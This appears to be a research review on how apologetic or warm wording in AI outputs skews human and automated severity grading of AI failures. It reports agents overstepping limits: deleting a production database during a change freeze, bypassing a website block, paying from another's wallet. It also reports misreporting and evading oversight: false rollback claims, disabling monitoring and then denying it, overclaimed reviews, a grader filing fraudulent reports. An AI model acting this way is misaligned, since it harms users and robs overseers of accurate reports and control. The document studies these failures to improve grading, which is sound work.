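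These results are compatible with those on flattery, because the flattering answers validated an opinion the user had expressed, whereas these rewrites added a mood to a piece of arithmetic. Some of the penalties may also have been deserved. One angry rewrite included the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", and plenty of people would prefer a clumsier answer to that. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which matters a lot when clarity is the main difference between the two answers. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, as one would expect if some of them had made the answer worse.

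The experiment had no human raters and no apologies. The sad answers come closest to a contrite error report, but they involved no error. If the result carried over to error reports, "I feel terrible about this" would count against an agent with a 2026 judge, whereas the refusal-style apology counted in its favour with most of the older judges. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check with matched pairs of error reports.

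Newer models are still swayed by emotional tone, though much less by the order of answers. Changing the emotional tone changed 17 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o, and between 29 and 38 for the 2026 judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any of the 2026 judges.

Tone can also undermine a common safeguard, in which a developer accepts an automated judge's confident verdicts and sends the doubtful ones to a second judge or a person. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text and are far cheaper to run. Irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and only 3% of those given with more than 90%, so the safeguard should work well for most such cues. Emotional tone was one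 of two exceptions that reversed even confident verdicts, so many of the verdicts it reversed would never be sent for a second check.

### Panels of judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested three panels of models, each deciding by majority vote, as a possible remedy for these biases. One panel contained the larger models from each family, and another contained the smaller models. For the third, they picked Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and the larger Llama 3, partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. All three panels agreed with the human annotators on 70% or 71% of pairs, about as often as the best single judge. The hand-picked panel was the least affected by irrelevant changes to the text, but the apology and the order of the answers still influenced it.

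The panel members' scores suggest why. In the test with two different models, the order of the answers moved win rates by 18 points for Llama and by 16 points in the opposite direction for Claude, so their votes would partly cancel. But both favoured the apology, by 66 and 46 points in the test with altered copies, so that bias would not cancel, and together they could outvote Command R Plus.

Current judges seem to react to tone in similar ways. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, when an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Adding more of these models to a panel would do little to reduce the effect of emotional wording.

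Automated judges differ in how much weight they give warmth. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 of them compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities. After the researchers excluded two judges that were badly affected by the order of the answers, any two judges that picked different winners still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Much of the disagreement over winners came from how much weight each judge gave those qualities. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

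Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs of answers that the researchers chose because models disagreed about them. The people agreed 93% of the time on the answers' qualities and 58% of the time on the winner. The exact rates mean little with so few hand-picked cases, but they fit the idea that a rater can see that one answer is merely warmer and still choose it.

When two automated judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 92% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues also had particular trouble with factual errors. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking automated judges narrower questions, such as whether a text contains misinformation, instead of which of two texts is safer. They did not test whether an apology would affect these answers less.

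## Grading failures in red-teaming and incident review

Red-teamers and incident reviewers grade failures, and companies use their grades to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or leave it running. A red-teamer who has tricked a chatbot into giving a harmful answer can read that answer directly, but an incident reviewer has to work out what happened in a database or on a server, and the first account may come from the agent that did the damage.

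### What severity scales measure

The five-point scale that Al Hasan and Biswas used for coding agents combines the damage with the effort needed to undo it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, grades the agent's conduct instead. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

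Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the incident within its tier. It rates overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

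These scales can rank the same incidents in opposite orders. Deleting 300 customer records could get a 5 for damage, but it would probably not qualify for METR's collection if the agent had only written a careless filter. An agent that broke out of its test environment but did no damage could score high for overreach.

OpenAI also sorts alerts about its own coding agents by severity. The highest level is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversation reached that level in five months, while about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many during red-teaming.

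The model's wording could affect every criterion in the two published scales:

| Criterion | Scale | How the wording could affect the grade | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Al Hasan and Biswas | A breezy report suggests a small loss and a distraught one a large loss | The database |
| Effort to undo it | Al Hasan and Biswas | "This can't be recovered" may stop people from trying | Backups, and an attempt to restore the data |
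| Overreach | METR | Regret suggests that the agent did not mean to exceed its instructions | The instructions, the actions and any recorded reasoning |
| Deception | METR | A frank-sounding apology makes concealment seem unlikely | The agent's report against the logs |

Grading of overreach is probably the most susceptible to tone. A June progress report by METR (2026) also defines overreach by how far the agent "knowingly" went. A log of commands doesn't directly show what an agent knew, so the reviewer has to infer it from what the agent did and wrote, including any expression of regret.

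Accidents and deliberate misconduct call for different responses. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent most severe harm from mistakes. For misalignment, they recommend treating the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and limiting its access. If an apology persuades a reviewer that a knowing violation was a mistake, the company may add a test when it should have restricted the agent's access. A model's openness about the harm doesn't show that it was a mistake either, since their definition of misalignment includes harm that a model makes no attempt to hide.

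Deception differs from the other criteria because the agent's words can themselves be the offence. A false report that the records have been restored deserves a higher deception score whether its tone is cheerful or grave, though reviewers may find it hard to ignore the tone.

Agreement between graders, a common test of whether a scale works, can miss an error that the graders share. If two reviewers both give the neutral deletion report a 5 and the contrite one a 4, they agree perfectly, but at least one of the grades is wrong. Low agreement would suggest a different problem, that the criteria leave a lot to impression. Just as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed more about refusals than about factual errors, reviewers would probably agree more about how many records are missing than about whether the agent knew it was exceeding its instructions.

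METR notes that public accounts of an incident often contain very little information, which makes grading harder. A reviewer with few facts may rely more on the agent's manner. Using Claude Opus 4.7 as a grader adds another problem because seven of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's report on that model. A model might find its own style of explanation more convincing than a person would, but METR's scores can't show whether it did.

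### Harmful text and harmful actions

A red-teamer might get a chatbot to write a phishing email that it introduces with "I'm really not comfortable with scams, but here is an example to help you stay safe." The reluctant opening may make the chatbot seem more responsible, but lowering the severity score because of it would be a mistake, since a criminal would delete that sentence and the email would work just as well. Most of the automated judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested made roughly this mistake when a false refusal was placed before a harmful answer.

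Tone inside the harmful text, however, can affect how much harm it does. A warm phishing email may fool more people than a stiff one, and a red-teamer who rates it as more severe for that reason is judging the harm correctly. Tone also counts when it is itself the failure, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. A red-teamer can decide whether to count tone by asking whether the wording would still be there when the text reached the person it could hurt.

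When a reviewer judges an agent's actions, the agent's words are mostly an account of what it did, but that account can determine whether anyone looks at the database. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. A reviewer who reads "All done, everything verified!" will open the logs that would reveal a failure only if they already suspect one.

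Tone could also affect which conversations reach a reviewer. OpenAI has used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. But this method depends on users becoming unhappy, so a reply that soothed the user after a serious mistake might keep the conversation out of the sample, while a curt reply to a trivial mistake might put one in. This is an inference about the method, not an OpenAI finding.

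### What the Replit agent said about its deletion

The agent that deleted a live database on Replit in July 2025 overstated the severity of its error, which is less expected than understating it. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the agent, had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent ran commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies (Nolan, Fortune, 2025).

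| Question | What the agent said | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Did it delete the data? | Yes, against explicit instructions | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data |
| Could Lemkin get the data back? | No, a rollback would not work | He recovered the data himself |
| How bad was the loss? | "I destroyed months of work in seconds" | The deletion was real, but the loss was not permanent |
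| Why did it happen? | It had panicked when its queries came back empty | No published log settles this |

Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent about the rollback. The Stack quotes a guide for new users explaining that a rollback also reverses database changes. On the scale Al Hasan and Biswas used, irreversible harm gets a 5, so a reviewer who relied on the agent's account would have graded the incident too severely. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the deletion.

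The false statement about the rollback in the Replit case was a factual claim that would have been misleading in any tone. The remorse may have made it easier to believe, because someone who has just confessed to a catastrophe doesn't seem likely to invent more bad news. Nobody can test that on this case, since there is no calm version of the same message to compare. The case does show that a contrite report doesn't necessarily play down an error.

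Reviewers should assess the agent's explanation separately from its confession. "Panicked" describes a frightened person who acted without thinking, which is a reason to blame someone less. But the agent offered this explanation after Lemkin had questioned it, so it is not a record of what led to the commands. A reviewer could accept that the agent broke the freeze, which the commands would show, and leave the cause blank until someone had examined the logs.

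The agent's earlier behaviour gave little reason to trust its apologies. According to Tom's Hardware, it had already written an apology email at Lemkin's request, and he found lies or half-truths in it. He still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day, the day before he discovered the deletion, partly because of its writing skills.

The first description of an incident can also persist after the known facts change. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, lists the case under a title ending in "Leading to Loss of Production Data". The title is accurate about the deletion, but someone who reads only the title would wrongly assume the loss was permanent.

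Public databases often rely on second-hand accounts. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) bases its classification on what a press article "explicitly states". When a journalist quotes an agent's confession at length, the agent's wording could affect how someone who never saw the conversation classifies the incident.

### Denials and doubts in OpenAI's October disclosures

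The Replit agent confessed to more harm than it had done, but one of the agents in OpenAI's October 2026 disclosures removed a tool that monitored its behaviour while moving a program to a new system, then told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also describes an agent that switched off alerts to the company's security team. Both agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

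A reviewer who read only the agent's statement about the monitoring tool would have recorded no incident. Tone had little to do with this, because a plain false denial is enough to mislead a reviewer. The reviewer would have needed the records of what the agent did. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, advises keeping records of an agent's actions and comparing them with the intended work.

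Besides records of actions, reviewers can examine the reasoning that many current models write before they act, which has a tone of its own. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. Whether this was ethical came up several times in its reasoning, but it went ahead. Another model made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test. Its reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the argument that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

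Readers might take these doubts as signs of a conscience and grade the model more gently, or as evidence that it knew it was doing something wrong. The second reading fits METR's definition of overreach better, since that definition concerns how far the agent knowingly went. A model that downloaded the data without hesitating could have been making a mistake, but that is harder to argue for one that had asked itself whether it should. Hesitation should therefore raise the overreach score if it has any effect, even though it makes the model more sympathetic. It shouldn't affect the damage estimate.

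OpenAI rated the hospital download "critical", but the automated grader in that exercise marked some of the model's responses correct. The grader was scoring a research task, so it may have checked only the answer, not how the model got it. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, warns that a scoring program rewards successful cheating when it fails to detect it. Nothing in the published account suggests that the model's tone influenced the grader.

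Most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by then occurred in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In the most recent incident, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. A company that relies on one model's account of another model's failure therefore has to check both models' accounts.

Logs are only useful while they remain complete. No agent in METR's 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. It adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring show that routine monitoring may not always be able to catch such incidents.

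### Does an apology predict what the model does next?

A reviewer who can't learn much about past damage from an apology might still use it to predict future behaviour. In people, remorse suggests more care next time. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for language models, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10.

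The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a short message. Each then saw the other's decision and chose its next move. With four models and several versions of the game, this produced 8,640 game records.

The second column of the table below compares how often a model apologised when it alone had defected with how often it apologised when only its opponent had. That column covers the games in which the models also learned about one earlier round. The last two columns show how often the model cooperated after a round in which both players defected.

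| Model | Extra apologies for its own defection (percentage points) | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95 | 100% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 99% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 79% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 49% | 94% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised when they had done something to apologise for and rarely otherwise, so their apologies were good evidence of past behaviour but much less useful for predicting what they would do next. Both models apologised after almost every defection of their own and then nearly always cooperated, which left too few unapologetic rounds for comparison (shown as dashes).

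Claude's apologies partly predicted its next move. After it alone had defected, it cooperated 73% of the time if it apologised and 41% if it didn't. But when only the other player had defected, it cooperated less often if it apologised (48% versus 68%). After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated only about half the time if it apologised but nearly always if it didn't, so a reviewer who trusted it more for apologising would have trusted it in the wrong rounds.

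When the models knew only about the latest round, Mistral apologised whenever only one player had defected, whether that was Mistral or its opponent. The ratio used earlier to measure how much an apology adds was therefore 1, and readers could not tell from the apology which player was at fault. Magnus and colleagues' complaint that chatbots apologise with or without grounds therefore fits some of these models far better than others.

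Offering to take on penalty points did not reliably predict cooperation either. In a second experiment, an apologising model could take on some of its opponent's points. Of the 30 rounds in which each model alone had defected, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 and Gemini in 8, and mutual cooperation followed each time they did. Mistral took on points in all 30 but cooperated in only 18. Claude took on points in 14, and mutual cooperation followed in 3 of those, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without taking on points. The difference between Claude's two groups could be due to chance (p is about .07 by Fisher's exact test).

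Mistral's strangest results came when it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. It apologised in all 30 rounds, wrote about rebuilding trust, transferred nothing and then defected every time.

Ufeoshi and colleagues describe these results only as associations. The models chose when to apologise, so the circumstances that prompted an apology may also have prompted cooperation. For example, Claude apologised for its own defection in about 70% of rounds when both players had apologised before, but in 23% when only Claude had. Some mismatches may also have come from confusion rather than bad faith, because Claude sometimes proposed that both players cooperate by choosing the option that meant defection.

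The game also differs from an incident such as a deleted database. Defecting is a choice to gain at someone else's expense, whereas writing a careless filter is a lapse of skill, so even a model whose apologies reliably predicted goodwill might write the same filter again. And because the four models behaved so differently, a reviewer who had learned to trust one model's apologies would have to assess the next model's separately.

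### Would professional graders react the same way?

The experiments on tone described so far mostly tested students, customers, crowdworkers and other members of the public. None tested people who grade AI failures for a living, so any claim that tone affects their judgments is an inference from these other groups.

There are reasons to expect warm or apologetic language to bias professional reviewers. Nisbett and Wilson's students were unaware of their own bias, and professional experience doesn't obviously give people better access to the causes of their judgments. Nursing supervisors were less inclined to discipline a nurse after an apology, and sympathy influenced professional judges in one of two experiments. Experts who compared AI answers preferred longer ones nearly as strongly as non-experts did.

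Professional graders also have advantages that most of these participants lacked. They expect failures, they can open the logs, and their grades have consequences. In Chaiken's study, readers whose judgments had consequences were no longer swayed by a speaker's likability. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, even though ordinary users approved of it. Training or working culture may also matter. In a study by Kox and colleagues, an artificial agent's apology restored trust among civilians but not among soldiers.

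Workload also matters. About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months is roughly ten each working day, which a team of specialists could examine with some care. But OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions in that time, and staff would never have read most of them. Where an automated monitor decides what people see, tone could influence the monitor first, and human experts couldn't correct the grade of an incident they never saw.

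The inference is probably weakest for noticing errors and estimating damage, since a professional with database access can count the missing records. It is stronger for judgments about what the agent knew or intended, because the logs may be ambiguous even to an expert and the agent's own words are part of the evidence. The existence of an effect is more certain than its direction. Someone who has read several hundred apologies from the same model may have stopped noticing them, or may be irritated enough to mark the next one down.

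## Measuring and reducing the effect of tone on severity ratings

A company can find out whether tone affects its own graders by showing them the same failures in different words. If it does, several methods can reduce the effect, though all are imperfect.

### Writing the versions

The test starts with a set of real failures, such as 40 incidents with coding agents. The organiser writes a neutral, a warm and a contrite report of each one, like the three reports of the 300 deleted records. Someone who will not be grading then lists the facts in each version, including what the agent did, what it damaged, why, and what it has repaired. The three lists must match. "I deeply regret this" adds only contrition, but it is easy to add a fact by accident, as with "I have paused the job", which reports a step that limits the harm.

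Length and position can also affect the ratings. A compliment at the top of the warm report pushes the deletion further down, so graders might miss it because of its position. The organiser can keep the deletion in the same place in every version, or add a fourth version with a bland opening sentence as long as the compliment. A few people outside the test should also rate how warm each version sounds, since the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiments found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

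Varying one feature of tone at a time shows which features affect the ratings. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used this approach to test AI reviewers on confident and hesitant rewrites of research papers. The confident rewrites had 0.7 hedges (words like "perhaps") and 3.2 boosters (words like "clearly") per 1,000 words. One variant cut the boosters to 1.4, and another raised the hedges to 7.0. A test of tone could similarly include emojis without praise, or regret without an admission of fault.

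A language model can write the versions easily, but it often changes more than the tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews in *RATE*. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole increase to the new first letter.

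Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original form, and compare the two rewrites. In the example, the second rewrite began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the apparent effect disappeared. For a report $y$ that was warm to begin with, the estimate would be

$$\text{tone effect} = S\big(\text{warm}(\text{neutral}(y))\big) - S\big(\text{neutral}(y)\big)$$

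where $S$ is the average score and "neutral" and "warm" are the two rewriting steps. The method works if rewriting causes the same unwanted changes in both directions. With apologies it may not. A model that adds contrition might also add "this was my fault", which is an admission, so someone still has to compare the lists of facts.

### Showing the reports and asking the questions

No grader should see two versions of the same failure, because the comparison would reveal the purpose of the test. The organiser can randomly divide the graders into three groups and rotate the versions among them. One group sees the first failure in neutral form, the second in warm form and the third in contrite form, while the other groups see different combinations. Every grader then scores all three tones, so a few unusually strict graders can't make one tone look worse than another.

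A drawback of this arrangement is that a gushing report may seem odder right after a dry one than it would by itself. The organiser can check for this by looking separately at the first report each person graded, when they had nothing to compare it with.

The questions should come in two stages:

1. The grader gives the report a severity score in the usual way and writes down any errors in it.
2. The organiser tells every grader what the error was, then asks how much harm it did, how far the agent was to blame, and what grade or response it deserves.

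The first stage shows whether graders noticed the error, and the second allows a fair comparison of harm ratings. Without the second stage, the harm ratings for the warm version would come only from graders who spotted the deletion despite the friendly wording, and those graders may be stricter than average. If tone changes the final grade but not the ratings of harm or blame, the graders are being lenient.

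Graders should also work without seeing anyone else's scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested automated judges on work with an earlier score attached. These scores were chosen at random from below the pass mark, and the paper concluded that such scores compromise the judges' independence.

### A worked example

Each score in the first stage can be divided into four parts:

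$$\text{rating} = \text{item severity} + \text{grader strictness} + \text{tone effect} + \text{noise}$$

Each failure is equally severe in every version, so its severity cancels out when the organiser subtracts the neutral score from the warm one. Random groups and rotation balance differences in how strictly graders score. The remaining difference between the scores reflects the effect of tone and some noise.

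Suppose that graders score 40 failures from 0 (trivial) to 4 (severe). The neutral versions average 2.7 and the warm versions 2.3. For each failure, the organiser subtracts the average neutral score from the average warm score, and the standard deviation of these 40 differences is 0.9. The standard error is

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.14$$

and the 95% interval for the shift is

$$-0.4 \pm 2.02 \times 0.142 \approx -0.69 \text{ to } -0.11$$

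The warm wording very probably lowered the scores, but the shift could be small or more than half a point. Forty failures give about an 80% chance of detecting a true shift of 0.4. Detecting a shift of 0.2 just as reliably would take about 160 failures.

The average doesn't show how the shift came about. Perhaps every grader took 0.4 off every warm report. But the average would also fall to 2.3 if 15% of graders missed the error completely and gave a 0, while the rest gave the same scores as before:

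$$0.85 \times 2.7 \approx 2.3$$

Graders need help judging severity in the first case and noticing errors in the second. The lists they wrote in the first stage would show which case had occurred.

The formula also works only if tone has the same effect on every failure. It may not, since apologies generally work less well after severe harm. A distraught tone could raise the scores for some failures and lower them for others, giving an average shift near zero. The organiser should therefore compare the shift for minor and severe failures, which takes a larger sample than measuring the overall average.

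### How a small shift affects escalation

A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4 may sound minor. Whether it matters depends on what the company does with the scores. Suppose that it sends every failure with an average score above 3 to a senior reviewer, and that the scores for neutral reports follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If warm wording lowers every score by the same amount, the number of failures that reach the senior reviewer changes as follows:

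| Shift in the average score | Failures above 3, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 354 |
| −0.11 (smallest shift in the interval) | 304 |
| −0.40 (best estimate) | 191 |
| −0.69 (largest shift in the interval) | 108 |

On the best estimate, the senior reviewer would see 163 fewer failures, a drop of almost half. With a threshold of 3.5, the number would fall from 159 to 67, a drop of 92, or about 58%.

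If every agent wrote equally warm reports, the company could lower its threshold to 2.6 to compensate. It is a greater problem when one agent is warm and another is curt. The company would then escalate fewer of the warm agent's failures even if both agents did the same damage, and might conclude that the warm agent was safer.

### Graders who change as they work

Grader strictness may not stay constant either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. In one of their examples, 20% of judgments come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting reply. The overall preference then moves by

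$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

or from 50% to 53% for two otherwise equal replies.

Adding raters who work under the same conditions provides less information than adding independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. In the matched-pair test, shared strictness cancels out because every rater scores every tone, but a shared reaction to tone doesn't. A test on one contractor's staff is therefore weak evidence of how tone affects another contractor's staff.

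Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit to look for traces of rater stress in trained models. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five replies to each prompt and measures features such as how soon the reply validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives before suggesting help. If stressed raters shaped the model, these features should be strongest in replies to distressed users, whereas a general preference for warmth should raise them across all four categories.

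The proposal has no data from raters yet. Its pilot would use three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B and would only test whether the measurements work. Even a clear result would not prove that stress was the cause, because a developer may have chosen to make its model especially comforting to people in distress.

The most direct test needs records of how each rater's choices changed with time and exposure to distressing material. Outside researchers rarely have these records, but a company that runs its own grading does. It could record how long each rater had been working and check whether the gap between scores for warm and neutral outputs grew during a shift.

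### Grading the logs before reading the report

A reviewer who starts with the logs sees the damage before any apology. The logs also contain much that agents' reports leave out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of thousands of real sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Many of these omissions are harmless, since few developers want a list of every file an agent opened.

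Other omissions are more misleading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and used the logs to see which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

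Forensic science has a formal version of this remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which investigators examine the evidence first, beginning with the most objective and least suggestive parts. In an example from *Biased and Biasing*, a detective watches camera recordings before reading eyewitness testimony. An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the idea. People who saw a suggested number before the background information gave estimates closer to that number than people who saw it afterwards.

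However, seeing the evidence first may not prevent later context from changing a judgment. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) gave 252 people who work on death investigations the same autopsy photographs of four gunshot deaths. The accompanying background information suggested either suicide or homicide. In one case, 22 of those who had seen only the photographs chose homicide and 2 chose suicide. After the same group read background information that suggested suicide, 3 chose homicide and 28 chose suicide.

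The published counts imply that participants who saw the photographs first agreed with the background in 74% of their final decisions, compared with 52% for those who read the background first. The information people saw last seems to have influenced them more.

Reviewers often had good reason to change their minds, because damage alone can't always show who caused it. An agent's account may also contain evidence, such as the location of a backup, but an expression of regret is not evidence of that kind. Reviewers could read the logs and record a severity score with their reasons before reading the agent's account, then change the score only if the account adds a fact they can check.

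The main drawback of checking agents' logs is the time it takes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe earlier studies in which people found the logs cumbersome to check, and a better interface improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's claims with its logs. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored with a simple prompt.

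The judgments of such tools need to be compared with people's, though. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to check 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 66, while a person who checked the same claims accepted 36.

### Removing the tone

Another option is to rewrite every report in neutral language before anyone grades it. This resembles blinding in a clinical trial, where the person who assesses the patients doesn't know who received the treatment.

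Evidence from trials suggests blinding matters most when a judgment is subjective. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no difference between blinded and unblinded assessors across all outcomes combined. For subjective outcomes alone, trials with unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment benefits, by about 0.23 standard deviations on continuous measures. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also found that unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits, but rated the certainty of most of this evidence as low. If the same holds for AI errors, rewriting outputs in a neutral tone should help raters more when they judge what an agent knew than when they count missing records.

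Rewriting answers in a uniform style has modestly reduced a different bias of automated judges, their preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers so that both had the same style. For the more biased of the two judges, a measure of self-preference fell from 8.4% to 7.2% with one style and to 5.9% with another. Most of the bias remained, perhaps because the answers' content also contributed to it.

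A rewrite can also delete information that a reviewer needs. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) used two sets of instructions to hide whether a person or an AI had written a comment in a peer review. Both sets banned the first person, hedges and emphatic adjectives, and the stricter one also banned recommendations and any evaluative stance. These rules make sense for that purpose but would be risky for an error report. "I may also have deleted some customer records" could become "The agent deleted some customer records", which states a suspicion as fact. The rewrite might also drop a warning to stop the nightly backup before it overwrites the last good copy, because the warning is a recommendation.

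The rewriting model may also add errors or drop an admission that it misclassifies as politeness, so someone has to check its facts against the original, which takes some of the time the company hoped to save. A rewrite can't reveal a deletion that the agent never mentioned. The company also has to keep the original for anyone who needs to judge the agent's manner, which can itself be a fault.

### Making the criteria specific

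Vague scales leave more room for irrelevant impressions. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn describes an experiment in which 1,549 teachers graded a short piece of writing by a second-grade pupil. Its two versions differed only in the name of the pupil's brother, Dashawn or Connor, which hinted that the pupil was Black or white. On a scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", about 30% of teachers rated the Dashawn version at grade level or better, compared with 35% for the Connor version. When the teachers graded with a rubric on how well the pupil had recounted an event, about 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings.

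The experiment is a useful comparison because changing the name, like changing the tone, left the quality of the work the same. But every teacher used the vague scale first and the rubric second, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. The scales also had different numbers of points. Quinn adds that earlier research found rubrics made grading more reliable only when teachers were trained to use them.

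A specific criterion for AI failures might assign a 3 to "data that staff can restore within a day" and a 4 to "data that nobody can restore". The grader then has to find out whether a backup exists, instead of guessing from how upset the agent sounds. Specific criteria work less well for blame, because no wording can make "the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions" something a grader can count.

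Detailed criteria don't always reduce the effect of tone on automated judges. *Style over Substance?* removed the rating-scale descriptions from an AI reviewer's instructions, and later the separate scores for four criteria. The gap in ratings between confident and hesitant versions of the same papers was large with or without them.

Rubric criteria can also let style affect ratings again. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), judges with rubrics generally became less accurate when the worse answer was longer or better formatted, especially for general chat and safety questions. Comparing several possible answers while writing the rubric helped discourage unnecessary style rules. A company that includes "communicates professionally" in a severity rubric similarly invites graders to give credit for a polished apology.

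### Scoring manner and harm separately

Combining several scores into one can hide changes in the individual scores. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, many users complained that newer models had lost its empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm five times with each of three OpenAI models. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and the researchers also combined the six scores into a weighted total.

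| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | .115 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | .001 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < .001 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | .582 |

The weighted total barely changed, although the models had become better at recognising crises and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Averaging scores over a whole conversation also hid problems. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognising the crisis but only 3.6 on the second and third replies, when the teenager was first describing the crisis.

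The study is weaker evidence that the users were wrong about empathy. An automated judge scored the replies instead of human raters, and nobody checked it against clinicians. The empathy scores were all close to the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. The researchers also told every model to "be warm", which could have made their tone more alike, and GPT-5-mini was the smallest model in its family. One of the researchers founded the company that runs the scoring system.

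Tone may also have affected the judge's scores, since most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested rated an answer safer when it opened with an apology. But the judge did not simply score a model higher or lower on everything, because the two safety scores moved in opposite directions.

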